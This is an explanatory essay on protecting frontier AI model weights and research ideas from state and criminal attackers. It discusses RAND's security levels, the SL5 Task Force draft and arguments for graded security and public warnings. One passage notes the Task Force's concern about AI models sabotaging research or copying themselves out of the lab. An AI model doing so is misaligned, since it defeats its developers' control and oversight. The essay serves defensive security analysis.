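RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other methods to steal them, so a score isn't the chance of a complete theft. The scores also assume a victim with only basic security, so a lab with much better defences can't infer from a 5 how it would fare. The scores are most useful for showing which methods become realistic as attackers get stronger.

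RAND used these scores to build the security levels, assigning each protective measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the method the measure was meant to stop. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so a measure against it belongs in SL4. The rule is cautious, since a chance of success just above 20% is enough to require a defence. RAND then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case some defences failed. A system has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5.

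### RAND's own qualifications

Anyone who cites the many scores of 5 for the strongest attackers should also mention that, according to RAND, even the most advanced states carry out operations at that level infrequently.

The experts disagreed most about these attackers, especially about whether they have ready access to many unknown software flaws and how much they can learn from leaked signals. They were even further apart on defence. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, and others thought that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. The case for SL5 requires both groups to be wrong, because SL5 would be unnecessary if SL3 were enough and futile if no system could do much to hinder OC5. RAND's scale is built on the view that the truth lies between these positions, but the interviews didn't settle whether it does.

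Publicly known attacks also understate the total. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they were aware of had never become public. A lack of known thefts is therefore not proof of safety, but the experts' accounts don't show how many hidden operations there are or whether any target AI labs.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND offered its levels as a guide, not a complete standard, and the Task Force set out to write one. Its technical group of about 100 members includes government security specialists, security engineers from frontier labs and people from data centre companies. A second group, made up of industry security leaders, advises on strategy. In March 2026 the Task Force produced a preliminary draft, version 0.1, which builds on a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.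 The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare.

The Task Force assumes the attacker is RAND's OC5. It also wants protection against AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, but it left measures specific to that danger for later versions.

Under the draft, a lab would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in smaller enclosures inside that network, where only software that the lab had tested and signed could run. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclosure. Frontier weights are large enough for such a limit to matter. At a hypothetical rate of 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about 116 days to copy out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they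 wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

The buildings would follow many of the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. They would have shielding to keep signals from escaping, entrances with two interlocking doors, and normally no windows. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

Employees would fall into five levels of sensitivity. Those at the lowest level would go through basic checks, while the lab would interview those at the top two levels and people who know them. The Task Force calls this the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but lists its adequacy as an open question. The Task Force is also unsure whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If they can't, labs may have to carry data between sites on physical media, which could rule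 out training one model across several sites.

### Preparing without predicting

The Task Force says it aims to give labs the option of SL5. By 2028 or 2029, a lab should be able to activate that level within six months of deciding to. The lab would do the slow work beforehand, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and setting up a vetting programme. It could leave some of the most disruptive changes, such as moving daily research onto an isolated network, until it needed them.

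Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could bring a lab to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. Some of the work is slow because other companies have to do it. The Task Force notes that chip makers need years to develop new security features, and that a lab that wants to influence a chip's design has to get involved while the chip is still being designed.

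A lab that starts building its defence only when it gets a warning will be exposed if the work takes longer than the warning period. If the defence takes five years to build and the warning comes one year before it is needed, the lab is exposed for four years. If the lab has already done the slow work and needs only another six months, it will be ready six months early.

A lab can accept this without believing that an attack is likely. It only has to think that it may need SL5 within about five years and may not get five years' notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about research know-how, recommending that organisations which might eventually need the highest levels plan their buildings, personnel programmes and supplier checks now.

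The argument from lead times depends on a forecast about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* attributes part of the urgency to predictions that AI could match human intelligence generally within one to three years. If progress were much slower, labs could wait longer before deciding. The argument lets a lab begin while knowing much less about how likely an attack is, but the lab still needs at least a rough idea to judge whether the option is worth its price. A lab that was certain no state would ever try to steal from it would have no reason to prepare.

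A prepared lab still needs to know when to activate the option. It can't wait for evidence of a theft, which would come too late if it came at all. The draft leaves each lab to set capability thresholds and to apply SL5 protection to models that pass them. The decision then depends mainly on what the model can do, which the lab can test far more easily than the intentions of foreign governments. But a lab under commercial pressure might set the thresholds too high, and six months could be too long if a model's abilities jumped suddenly.

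The two timetables are hard to reconcile, because five years from early 2026 is 2031, at least a year after the Task Force's target. Gekker and colleagues may be too pessimistic, or labs may only be able to activate something short of full SL5 by 2029. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work had to happen within one or two years and was probably already about three years late. Starting late is a good reason for labs to begin immediately, but it also makes them less likely to finish on time.

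Gekker and colleagues also have a commercial interest. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI labs, and they disclose that the company may profit if others follow their recommendations. RAND had people without a financial stake review the paper and told them about the conflict. The five-year estimate is still an expert judgement, and no lab has yet shown how long the job takes.

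### Why labs may spend too little

A developer whose model was stolen could lose sales and its lead over competitors. If the thief used the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, other people would suffer most of the damage. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A lab that counted only its own loss would value any reduction in the risk at one eleventh of what that reduction is worth to the lab and everyone else combined.

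The usual commercial pressures on a careless company may also be weak here, because customers won't leave and the share price won't fall over a theft that nobody notices. Gekker and colleagues add that global competition may discourage labs from spending on security if they see it as a disadvantage. Strict controls slow a lab's researchers immediately, while rivals without such controls pull ahead.

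Society bears much of the loss from a successful attack, which is an argument for the government to pay for some of the protection or require it. Thiergart suggests that governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a certain level of security. PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft* reports a think tank's proposal for federal standards for high-security data centres, with government and industry testing advanced protections together. Society's share of the loss doesn't by itself show that SL5 is the right level, because the public can also overspend on an unlikely danger.

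Some protection is hard for a private company to buy at any price. Government agencies have secret intelligence about foreign spies and can test a lab with methods that private testers would struggle to copy. They may also be able to check employees' backgrounds more thoroughly. Gekker and colleagues also want the US government to adopt a policy on how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of AI models, for example with sanctions. A credible threat of punishment could make an attempt less likely, adding to the protection from locks and vetting, which make an attempt less likely to succeed.

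Thiergart thinks labs can't simply adopt the government's existing rules for secrets. Official clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing up information as strictly as secret programmes usually do would slow research too much. Thiergart hopes new kinds of checks can make up for this. If they can't, labs will have to choose between the staff and speed they want now and the protection SL5 is meant to provide.

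### Can a private lab stop such an attacker?

Sceptics can point out that no private company will stop a thousand specialists with a billion dollars. In 2024 RAND itself wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Labs are still far from SL5. Security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

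Supporters of SL5 largely agree that this describes what a lab can do alone today. Thiergart expects SL5, unlike the lower levels, to require industry and government to work together. The objection is therefore strongest against a rule making labs solely responsible for defeating a foreign state, and weaker against a plan in which labs prepare their side of a shared defence. That plan still fails if the government never does its part.

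An imperfect defence can also be useful. Thiergart thinks labs can at least make attacks much more expensive. This would help because even a leading state can run far fewer top-priority operations than standard ones. If only a top-priority operation can steal the weights, the state has to weigh the lab against military secrets and its other targets. Better security may therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success.

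This reply is weaker for the most valuable models. A model that can automate AI research may be a state's top target, and the state may consider a billion dollars a low price for it. Raising the attacker's costs is therefore more likely to protect ordinary frontier models than the ones the Task Force worries about most. Protecting those would require defences with a good chance of stopping an OC5 operation, and nobody has yet demonstrated such defences at an AI lab.

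SL5 is most practical for a model that a lab uses only internally. RAND did not believe in 2024 that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The isolated network in the Task Force's draft is for training, research and use inside the lab. Thiergart's list of unsolved problems includes whether a lab could keep running a model at all under SL5. A lab that wants to sell access to the model over the internet must find a way to do so without opening a path to the weights, accept weaker protection, or give up the sales.

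## The case for matching the assumed attacker to the risk

Hardly anyone wants a lab to guard everything it owns against a thousand-person state operation, and even the SL5 Task Force lets labs decide which models need its draft standard. People who favour a graded approach would make a weaker attacker the default. They would consider what a particular model could do in the wrong hands and assume a stronger attacker only as the danger grows. The strictest protection slows research, and they argue that a limited security budget should go first to stopping the common attacks that do most of the harm.

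### Mossad or not-Mossad

In *This World of Ours*, a comic essay for the magazine of the computing association USENIX, Mickens (2014) argued that most threat models are far too elaborate. Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, reduced them to the question of whether your adversary is the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

The essay argues that a good password and some caution with email will probably protect you if your attacker is not the Mossad, and that nothing will if it is. It jokes that a Mossad that wants your data will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. Its table of threats and solutions recommends strong passwords against a vengeful ex, and strong passwords plus common sense against organised criminals. Against the Mossad, it suggests "Magical amulets?", or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and adds that these won't work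 either.

Mickens used the jokes to criticize researchers' priorities. He wanted them to help people create strong passwords they could remember, and thought too many preferred exotic problems, such as hijacking a pacemaker with a garage door opener and a Pringles can.

For an AI lab, this division leaves out important threats between the spammer and the Mossad. Ten professional criminals with a million dollars (OC3) can get past a good password. Leading states can run far more standard operations (OC4) than top-priority ones, and an SL4 system should stop most of the standard ones. So a lab that had given up on stopping the Mossad's best effort would still have good reasons to spend money on security. Mickens was also writing about ordinary people's email, which no intelligence service is likely to want much.

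The essay is more useful to a lab as advice about what to do first. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could steal research ideas through exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. These methods need little skill because they rely on mistakes by the lab's own staff. A lab that pays for shielded walls before it secures its passwords is spending its money in the wrong order.

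### Why most people escape attack

When Florêncio and Herley published *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* in 2011, about two billion people were online, and most of them ignored most of the security advice they received. Yet estimates put the share whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%. If security were only as good as its weakest link, as engineers often say, most internet users would have lost their money long ago.

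Their explanation is that most internet criminals attack people in bulk, so an attack has to pay on average. In slightly simplified notation:

Expected profit = (1 − S) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, S is the chance that a bank or website stops the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking everybody. The sum covers all users, so careful users protect careless ones by making the attack less profitable.

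One of their examples is a criminal who guesses passwords from the names of people's dogs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding out each dog's name costs $2 and the criminal does this for a million people. If one account in a thousand opens and each yields $500, the criminal spends $2 million to steal $500,000. Because the attack loses money, you will probably get away with using your dog's name, even though it is a terrible password policy.

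The calculation changes when an attacker wants one particular person's account. This attacker looks for that person's weakest link, where an attack has the best chance of success for its cost. Florêncio and Herley exclude such attackers from their model, as well as those who value something beyond its market price. A state that wants a frontier model is likely to have a particular target and to value it beyond its market price.

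Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) extends the argument to criminals who choose their victims individually. They have to find somebody worth attacking, break in, and turn what they find into money, and any of these steps can make the attacks unprofitable. If only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs to succeed once in 20 attempts, the criminal must find some visible trait that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. Most assets that somebody could break into are safe because nobody targets them. Herley concludes that defenders should choose which attacks to neglect, starting with those that are hardest to profit from, such as spying on a nearby screen or keyboard.

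A frontier lab can't neglect those attacks so easily. The companies that train the best models are well known, so a state doesn't need to search for its victim, and it can use stolen weights without selling them. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that criminals who put effort into each victim need value to be visible and concentrated in very few places. Frontier weights fit that description very well.

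Few states would mount a top-priority operation against most of what a lab owns, such as last year's model when a free one is just as good, or a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries. The economics therefore supports a graded approach, though a lab's best models may still need the highest grade. Herley also accepts that blocking every possible attack is appropriate in some "high-assurance settings".

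Herley also objects to a popular textbook's advice to protect computer systems "to a degree consistent with their value", because it is too vague to help anyone decide which attacks to neglect. A lab that says its security is proportionate to the risk has the same problem until it states which attacker it assumes for each model.

### Why defences accumulate

Herley also points out, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), that a breach shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. For example, a theft would confirm the claim that a password of six lowercase letters will end in theft, but years without one can't refute it, since the theft may not have happened yet. Herley had used such a password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble.

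One successful attack shows that a set of defences is insufficient, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary. That would require finding a system that lacks the defence and will never be successfully attacked, and nobody can observe all of a system's future. New attacks therefore give engineers reasons to add defences, but nothing they observe gives them a reason to remove one.

Over time this can produce impossible demands. Using a different random password for every account is a good way to stop one leak from exposing the others. But Herley cites a calculation that doing this for 100 accounts, with passwords of moderate strength, takes as much memorising as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

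Even the weaker claim that a measure improves security is hard to test. If people who use the measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, it may still improve security, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work as a condition, because if the defence seems to make no difference, its supporters can always reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

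If a lab builds all of SL5 and detects no theft for ten years, supporters can credit the defences and sceptics can say that nobody tried. RAND's categories help a little because they specify an attacker with a thousand people and a billion dollars, which is much more precise than "sufficiently motivated". A lab can also hire testers to find out whether a particular measure stops a particular method. It may learn from such a test that it falls short of SL5, but not whether it needed SL5.

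AI labs are worse off than Herley's argument suggests. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, as they usually do when money disappears from a bank account. A thief who copies a model's weights may leave no sign. The lab could then keep believing its defences were sufficient after they had failed, so even the testable half of Herley's distinction becomes hard to test.

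Herley allows that neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very high-value targets, and doesn't conclude that untestable defences are worthless. The argument also applies to cheap measures such as password rules, so it isn't enough on its own to justify a lab stopping at SL3. It is more useful for deciding which defences to be most suspicious of. Herley considers waste less serious when most of the money or effort is spent once, at the start, and more serious when people have to keep making an effort. A shielded building takes most of its money and effort during construction, while a rule that two people must always be in the room takes effort every day.

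A graded plan can also include a rule for reducing protection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Once an open model can do everything an older closed model can, a state has much less reason to steal the older one. The lab can then relax the older model's defences without having to prove they were never needed, though it should first check that the old weights don't reveal methods it still wants to keep secret.

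### What the highest levels do to research

RAND's 2026 framework for protecting research ideas gives the most detailed account of what strict security would do to a lab's daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, some of whom met for a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The framework's five insight security levels match the five attacker categories and add to the protections for weights. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

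| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of new measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions | Very small |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted disks; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for AI research; formal compartments for sensitive projects | Noticeable |
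| 4 | Standard state operations | No AI coding assistants that run outside the lab; strict rules on foreign travel; employees report relationships | Likely to change how the whole organisation operates |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | No remote work on protected ideas; living quarters on site; nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems are down |

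The ban on working in more than one compartment may be the hardest rule for researchers to accept, since AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas. Slower research means forgoing large gains in this field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Gains of that size are also why a rival would want to steal the algorithms.

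The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the price for a particular organisation. Those who wanted strong security generally didn't deny that it would be expensive, nor did those who stressed the expense generally deny the need for security. Opinions on physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals, depended partly on professional background. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states.

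The framework leaves this open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in their summary that organisations must weigh each idea's value and potential for misuse against the costs of protecting it. Some ideas give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them, while others remain valuable for years. A lab that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its research ideas might reasonably protect the weights at level 4 and the ideas at level 2.

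A lab that does this weighing alone will probably set the level too low, because other people would bear much of the damage from a theft. The graded approach therefore needs someone outside the lab to check the grades, so the lab has to write them down.

### How developers write down their grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, compares the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies had published by late 2025. A framework typically sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the protections that should follow when a model crosses one, which can include information security against theft of the model. The protections are designed to increase with the model's capabilities, but companies can also take other effects into account. In its framework, for example, Google DeepMind recommends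 lower security levels where it judges that the harm to innovation from higher ones would be unwarranted.

To grade a model in this way, a lab has to think about who would use a stolen copy as well as who could steal it. For a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the main worry is a capable criminal group that steals the weights and sells or leaks them. Amateurs are unlikely to get past decent security themselves, and a state that already has such weapons may gain little from the model. This points to something like SL3. States with large data centres would gain the most from a model that can automate AI research, and they are also the attackers most able to steal it, so the same reasoning leads to SL4 or SL5 for that model.

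Outsiders can check such reasoning only if a lab states it clearly. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%. The scores cover much more than security and reflect what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, they suggest that a reader of a typical framework would struggle to predict when the company will strengthen its protection.

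Zhang finds a related gap in how developers test models for misuse. To judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, a developer has to assume something about that person's skill, money and time. Zhang argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated or change them from one test to another, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing begins:

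- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time available

Zhang is writing about people who misuse a model, not people who steal one. But RAND describes its attacker categories in much the same terms, and a lab could fill in the same list for the attackers its security should stop. It could then list the attackers it doesn't expect to stop, so that governments would know where the lab needs help.

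### What the law adds

The European Union and California now build legal duties around these frameworks. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

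Fines for breaking written commitments could encourage developers to promise less. A lab that commits to stopping standard state operations risks a fine if it doesn't take the steps it described, but it would risk much less by promising only "appropriate" security, because breaking such a vague promise is hard to prove. The effect may be slight, since a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of SL4, but it works against the clear commitments that a graded approach needs.

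Zhang observes that governments have so far addressed weapons and cyber misuse mostly by requiring transparency, and have seldom prescribed technical measures. Nuclear regulation goes much further, because the NRC itself chooses the attacker that security must be designed against. An AI regulator could do the same by setting one attacker for each class of model. Labs would then no longer decide for themselves how strong an attacker to assume.

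### When a graded plan comes too late

Supporters of SL5 reasonably reply that a graded plan strengthens security after a model becomes more dangerous, even though AI can improve in months. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take at least five years, so a lab that starts work only when a model crosses the threshold will probably see several more generations of models before it finishes.

To protect a model from the start, a lab has to grade it before training, based on the abilities it expects the model to have. This is earlier than a framework may suggest. The lab can test the model's abilities only once the weights exist, and by then a thief can copy them. Holding back the model's release doesn't prevent this, since a thief can steal unreleased weights.

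People who favour grading can accept this and move the trigger earlier. Suppose a lab expects that in six years, give or take two, it will train a model that needs SL5. If it plans for the middle of that range, it can wait a year before starting the five-year job. If it plans for the early end, it is already a year late. Stelling and colleagues recommend adding safety margins to thresholds because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. With a margin wide enough to cover that range, a frontier lab should probably be working on the slow parts of SL5 already, even if it grades its present models at SL3.

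That brings the graded approach quite close to the SL5 Task Force's plan to do the slow work early and leave the most disruptive rules for later. Herley's distinction between one-off and recurring costs supports the same division. The two camps still disagree about how many labs should pay for the early work and how likely a dangerous model has to be before that work starts. A lab with no plans to train such a model could reasonably stay at a lower security level, while the SL5 argument applies mainly to the few leading companies. Whether even they should pay depends on the break-even probability, the yearly chance of attack above which a defence is worth its cost.

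A graded plan must also cover the case where the model is ready before its defences are. Stelling and colleagues think that a framework should commit the developer to pause development or deployment until it has sufficient controls. Pausing deployment alone wouldn't protect against theft, because the weights would stay on the same servers. The lab would have to stop before training the model or move the weights somewhere much safer. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry if each company relaxes because another has. If a lab puts off the early security work and won't delay the model either, it will end up guarding its most dangerous model with defences chosen for a weaker attacker.

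## The case for warning the public about state attackers

If someone steals a dangerous model because a lab guarded it too weakly, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the lab's security. Some writers and former officials want to tell those people about the danger now and bluntly. They argue that by the time anyone can prove a theft, it will be too late to undo.

### "Lock Down the Labs"

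Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In its security essay, "Lock Down the Labs", he accuses the leading labs of handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

Aschenbrenner begins with attacks that states, and sometimes weaker attackers, have already carried out. They have hacked iPhones using only a phone number, broken into an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government. They did all this without an all-out race for AGI. He expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence service, and they would then try much harder. The record is strong evidence of what these attackers can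 do, but it lists only successes, so we can't tell from it how often such operations fail.

Aschenbrenner thinks the value of stolen weights depends on the model. He thought GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind it. He worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before that research starts to speed itself up. China could then speed up its own research in the same way, and any American lead would vanish. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time to make the technology safe, but a lead of one or two months would mean a reckless race. So the theft would matter to the public even if the United States still finished first.

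Research secrets matter sooner, because labs are developing the methods for AGI years before they train it. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make computing power go about three times as far each year, or half an order of magnitude. Over four years that comes to:

10^(4 × 0.5) = 100

A thief who took four years of such ideas would gain as much as from a hundredfold increase in computing power. By one estimate, American export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. By these figures, a single year of leaked ideas could cancel out the effect of the controls.

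He then argued that the labs were easy targets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He also described how Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took AI secrets by pasting them into Apple's Notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them.

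Competition discourages labs from fixing this, as Gekker and colleagues also describe. Aschenbrenner argues that if every lab accepted a 10% slowdown for the sake of security, the country's advantage would grow at 90% of the old speed instead of leaking away at once. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that stopping the strongest states would take about a third of an AI company's total budget.

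A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance below 10% would require something close to a government project. Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the National Security Agency (NSA). Voters and legislators control these powers, not lab security teams, which is a good reason to address the public as well as the labs.

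### The concession about China's effort

Aschenbrenner also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it wasn't yet fully convinced of AGI's importance and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts to steal the technology. This gave him hope, because labs could start by stopping ordinary economic espionage, which he thought private companies could probably manage, and strengthen their defences as the attackers tried harder.

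The concession limits what the argument establishes about 2024, because it treats industrial espionage as already happening and a top-priority state operation as still to come. The essay's tone makes this easy to miss, especially since it quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading everything. Aschenbrenner also predicted flatly that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the public can't easily tell whether he was right because a leaked idea may leave no trace.

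China's security services have since noticed frontier models. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, had named one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as risks to China's critical infrastructure. That fear gives the ministry a reason to want copies, but Chen's remarks don't show how much effort it puts into getting them. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US government commission, was more measured than Aschenbrenner, saying that China "may want to steal" weights, algorithms or chips, but that it appears to be running a different race from American companies, which are pursuing AGI regardless of cost. If so, part of the concession may still hold.

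### What former officials add

In July 2026 several former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, argued that anyone in China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at frontier model companies. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind because the fight against terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. If McMaster is right, a lack of reported spying at AI labs is less reassuring, because agencies that aren't looking for spies there will find few.

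Feith also testified to the committee, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that the labs are "prime targets for foreign intelligence services". Feith compared them with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies got into even though the government had hidden it in the desert. AI researchers, by contrast, travel, publish and change jobs freely. Feith's example of a theft was Ding, who took more than 2,000 pages while secretly building a business in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The case shows that one insider could steal from a leading AI developer, but it does not resemble an operation by a thousand specialists.

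*America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Heiding and former US National Cyber Director Inglis that was reposted on QOSHE, relies on the longer history of industrial theft. It cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. One victim, American Superconductor, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value after a Chinese wind turbine company stole its control software. The article also describes recently discovered flaws in AI infrastructure, including one in Nvidia's systems that could have let an attacker steal model weights. Heiding and Inglis are blunt about the vulnerability, but they acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone exploited these flaws before researchers found them.

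Others have focused on what the labs should do. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that labs should "frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Her recommendation applies whether or not an attack has begun.

### The Gladstone report

After a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all of America's frontier labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. This is a stronger warning than most former officials have given in public. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security.

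Their evidence of vulnerability is fairly specific. They visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who worked out how an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion site. The site's security chief estimated that repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws at the company that together would have let someone steal valuable model weights undetected. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

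The evidence of penetration is much thinner, at least in the published version. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience judged that the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told Gladstone that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former senior intelligence official mentioned secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research. The Harrises name none of these people, and they give no date, model or method for any theft of weights.

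The Harrises add that Americans should assume China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have, partly because the secrets are so easy to steal. They also think China has passed these secrets on to its leading AI companies, though they note in a footnote that they have no specific information about which ones. Weak security and a persistent attacker make theft more probable, but weak security alone can't justify "almost certainly", so the Harrises' high confidence must come from the unnamed sources.

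### Warning about an attacker without designing against it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They write that a state needs only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack to spy on most companies' AI projects. They also expect states to sabotage a rival's project if it threatens to give that rival overwhelming power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

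They nonetheless call SL5, security that could stop a superpower, "implausible", and recommend designing against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They argue that closing every route a top state could use could take years and cripple American competitiveness. They note that more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that forcing them out would send their skills abroad. They worry more about a public leak that would give terrorists a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction than about theft by one superpower.

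Hendrycks and colleagues see some value in espionage, because a state that can look inside a rival's project is less likely to attack it out of fear. People who agree with them can warn the public forcefully about state spying and still design security for a weaker attacker.

### Informing, mobilising and precaution

People give three different reasons for warning the public, often in the same speech.

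One reason to warn the public is to inform them. If a stolen model could help somebody attack hospitals or build a weapon, the people at risk have a claim to know, just as people living below a dam have a claim to know about cracks in it. They can use the information to decide whom to vote for, what to demand from labs and how much to pay for protection. The warning needs to be accurate, including about how likely the attack is, because somebody who hears "almost certain" when the evidence supports "possible" is worse informed than before.

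Another reason to warn the public is to mobilise people. Labs won't pay for enough security on their own, governments move slowly, and alarm gets budgets and laws passed. Feith complained that China's advances had produced "Sputnik warnings without a Sputnik response", meaning that Washington had been warned but had not acted as it did after the Soviet Union launched its satellite in 1957. Beall (2025) told a House committee that he was grateful for the countless headlines about America's AI race with China because they had at least partly woken people up. A warning can mobilise people even if it is inaccurate, as long as they believe it.

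The third is precaution, which holds that a missed warning does more harm than a false one. Aschenbrenner's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed colleagues to keep their fission research secret around 1940. Enrico Fermi thought this absurd, but reluctantly held back some measurements on graphite. German physicists had made an error about graphite, and without Fermi's results to correct it, they chose a worse route to a bomb. Szilard didn't know they would make that mistake, and if he and Fermi had waited for proof that the Germans needed the data, it would have been published.

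Some invented numbers show what precaution permits. Suppose a missed warning costs fifty times as much as a false one, and that a warning prevents the whole loss. If p is the chance of an attack, warning pays when:

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true whenever p is above about 2%. At a 5% chance, the speaker should certainly warn, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false alarms. So a warning can be justified even if the attack is unlikely and never happens.

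The calculation justifies warning the public even when the probability is low, but it doesn't justify presenting a 5% risk as a 95% risk. Speakers can state the low probability and describe the damage. If they exaggerate because nobody acts on a 5% risk, they are trying to mobilise people rather than take a precaution.

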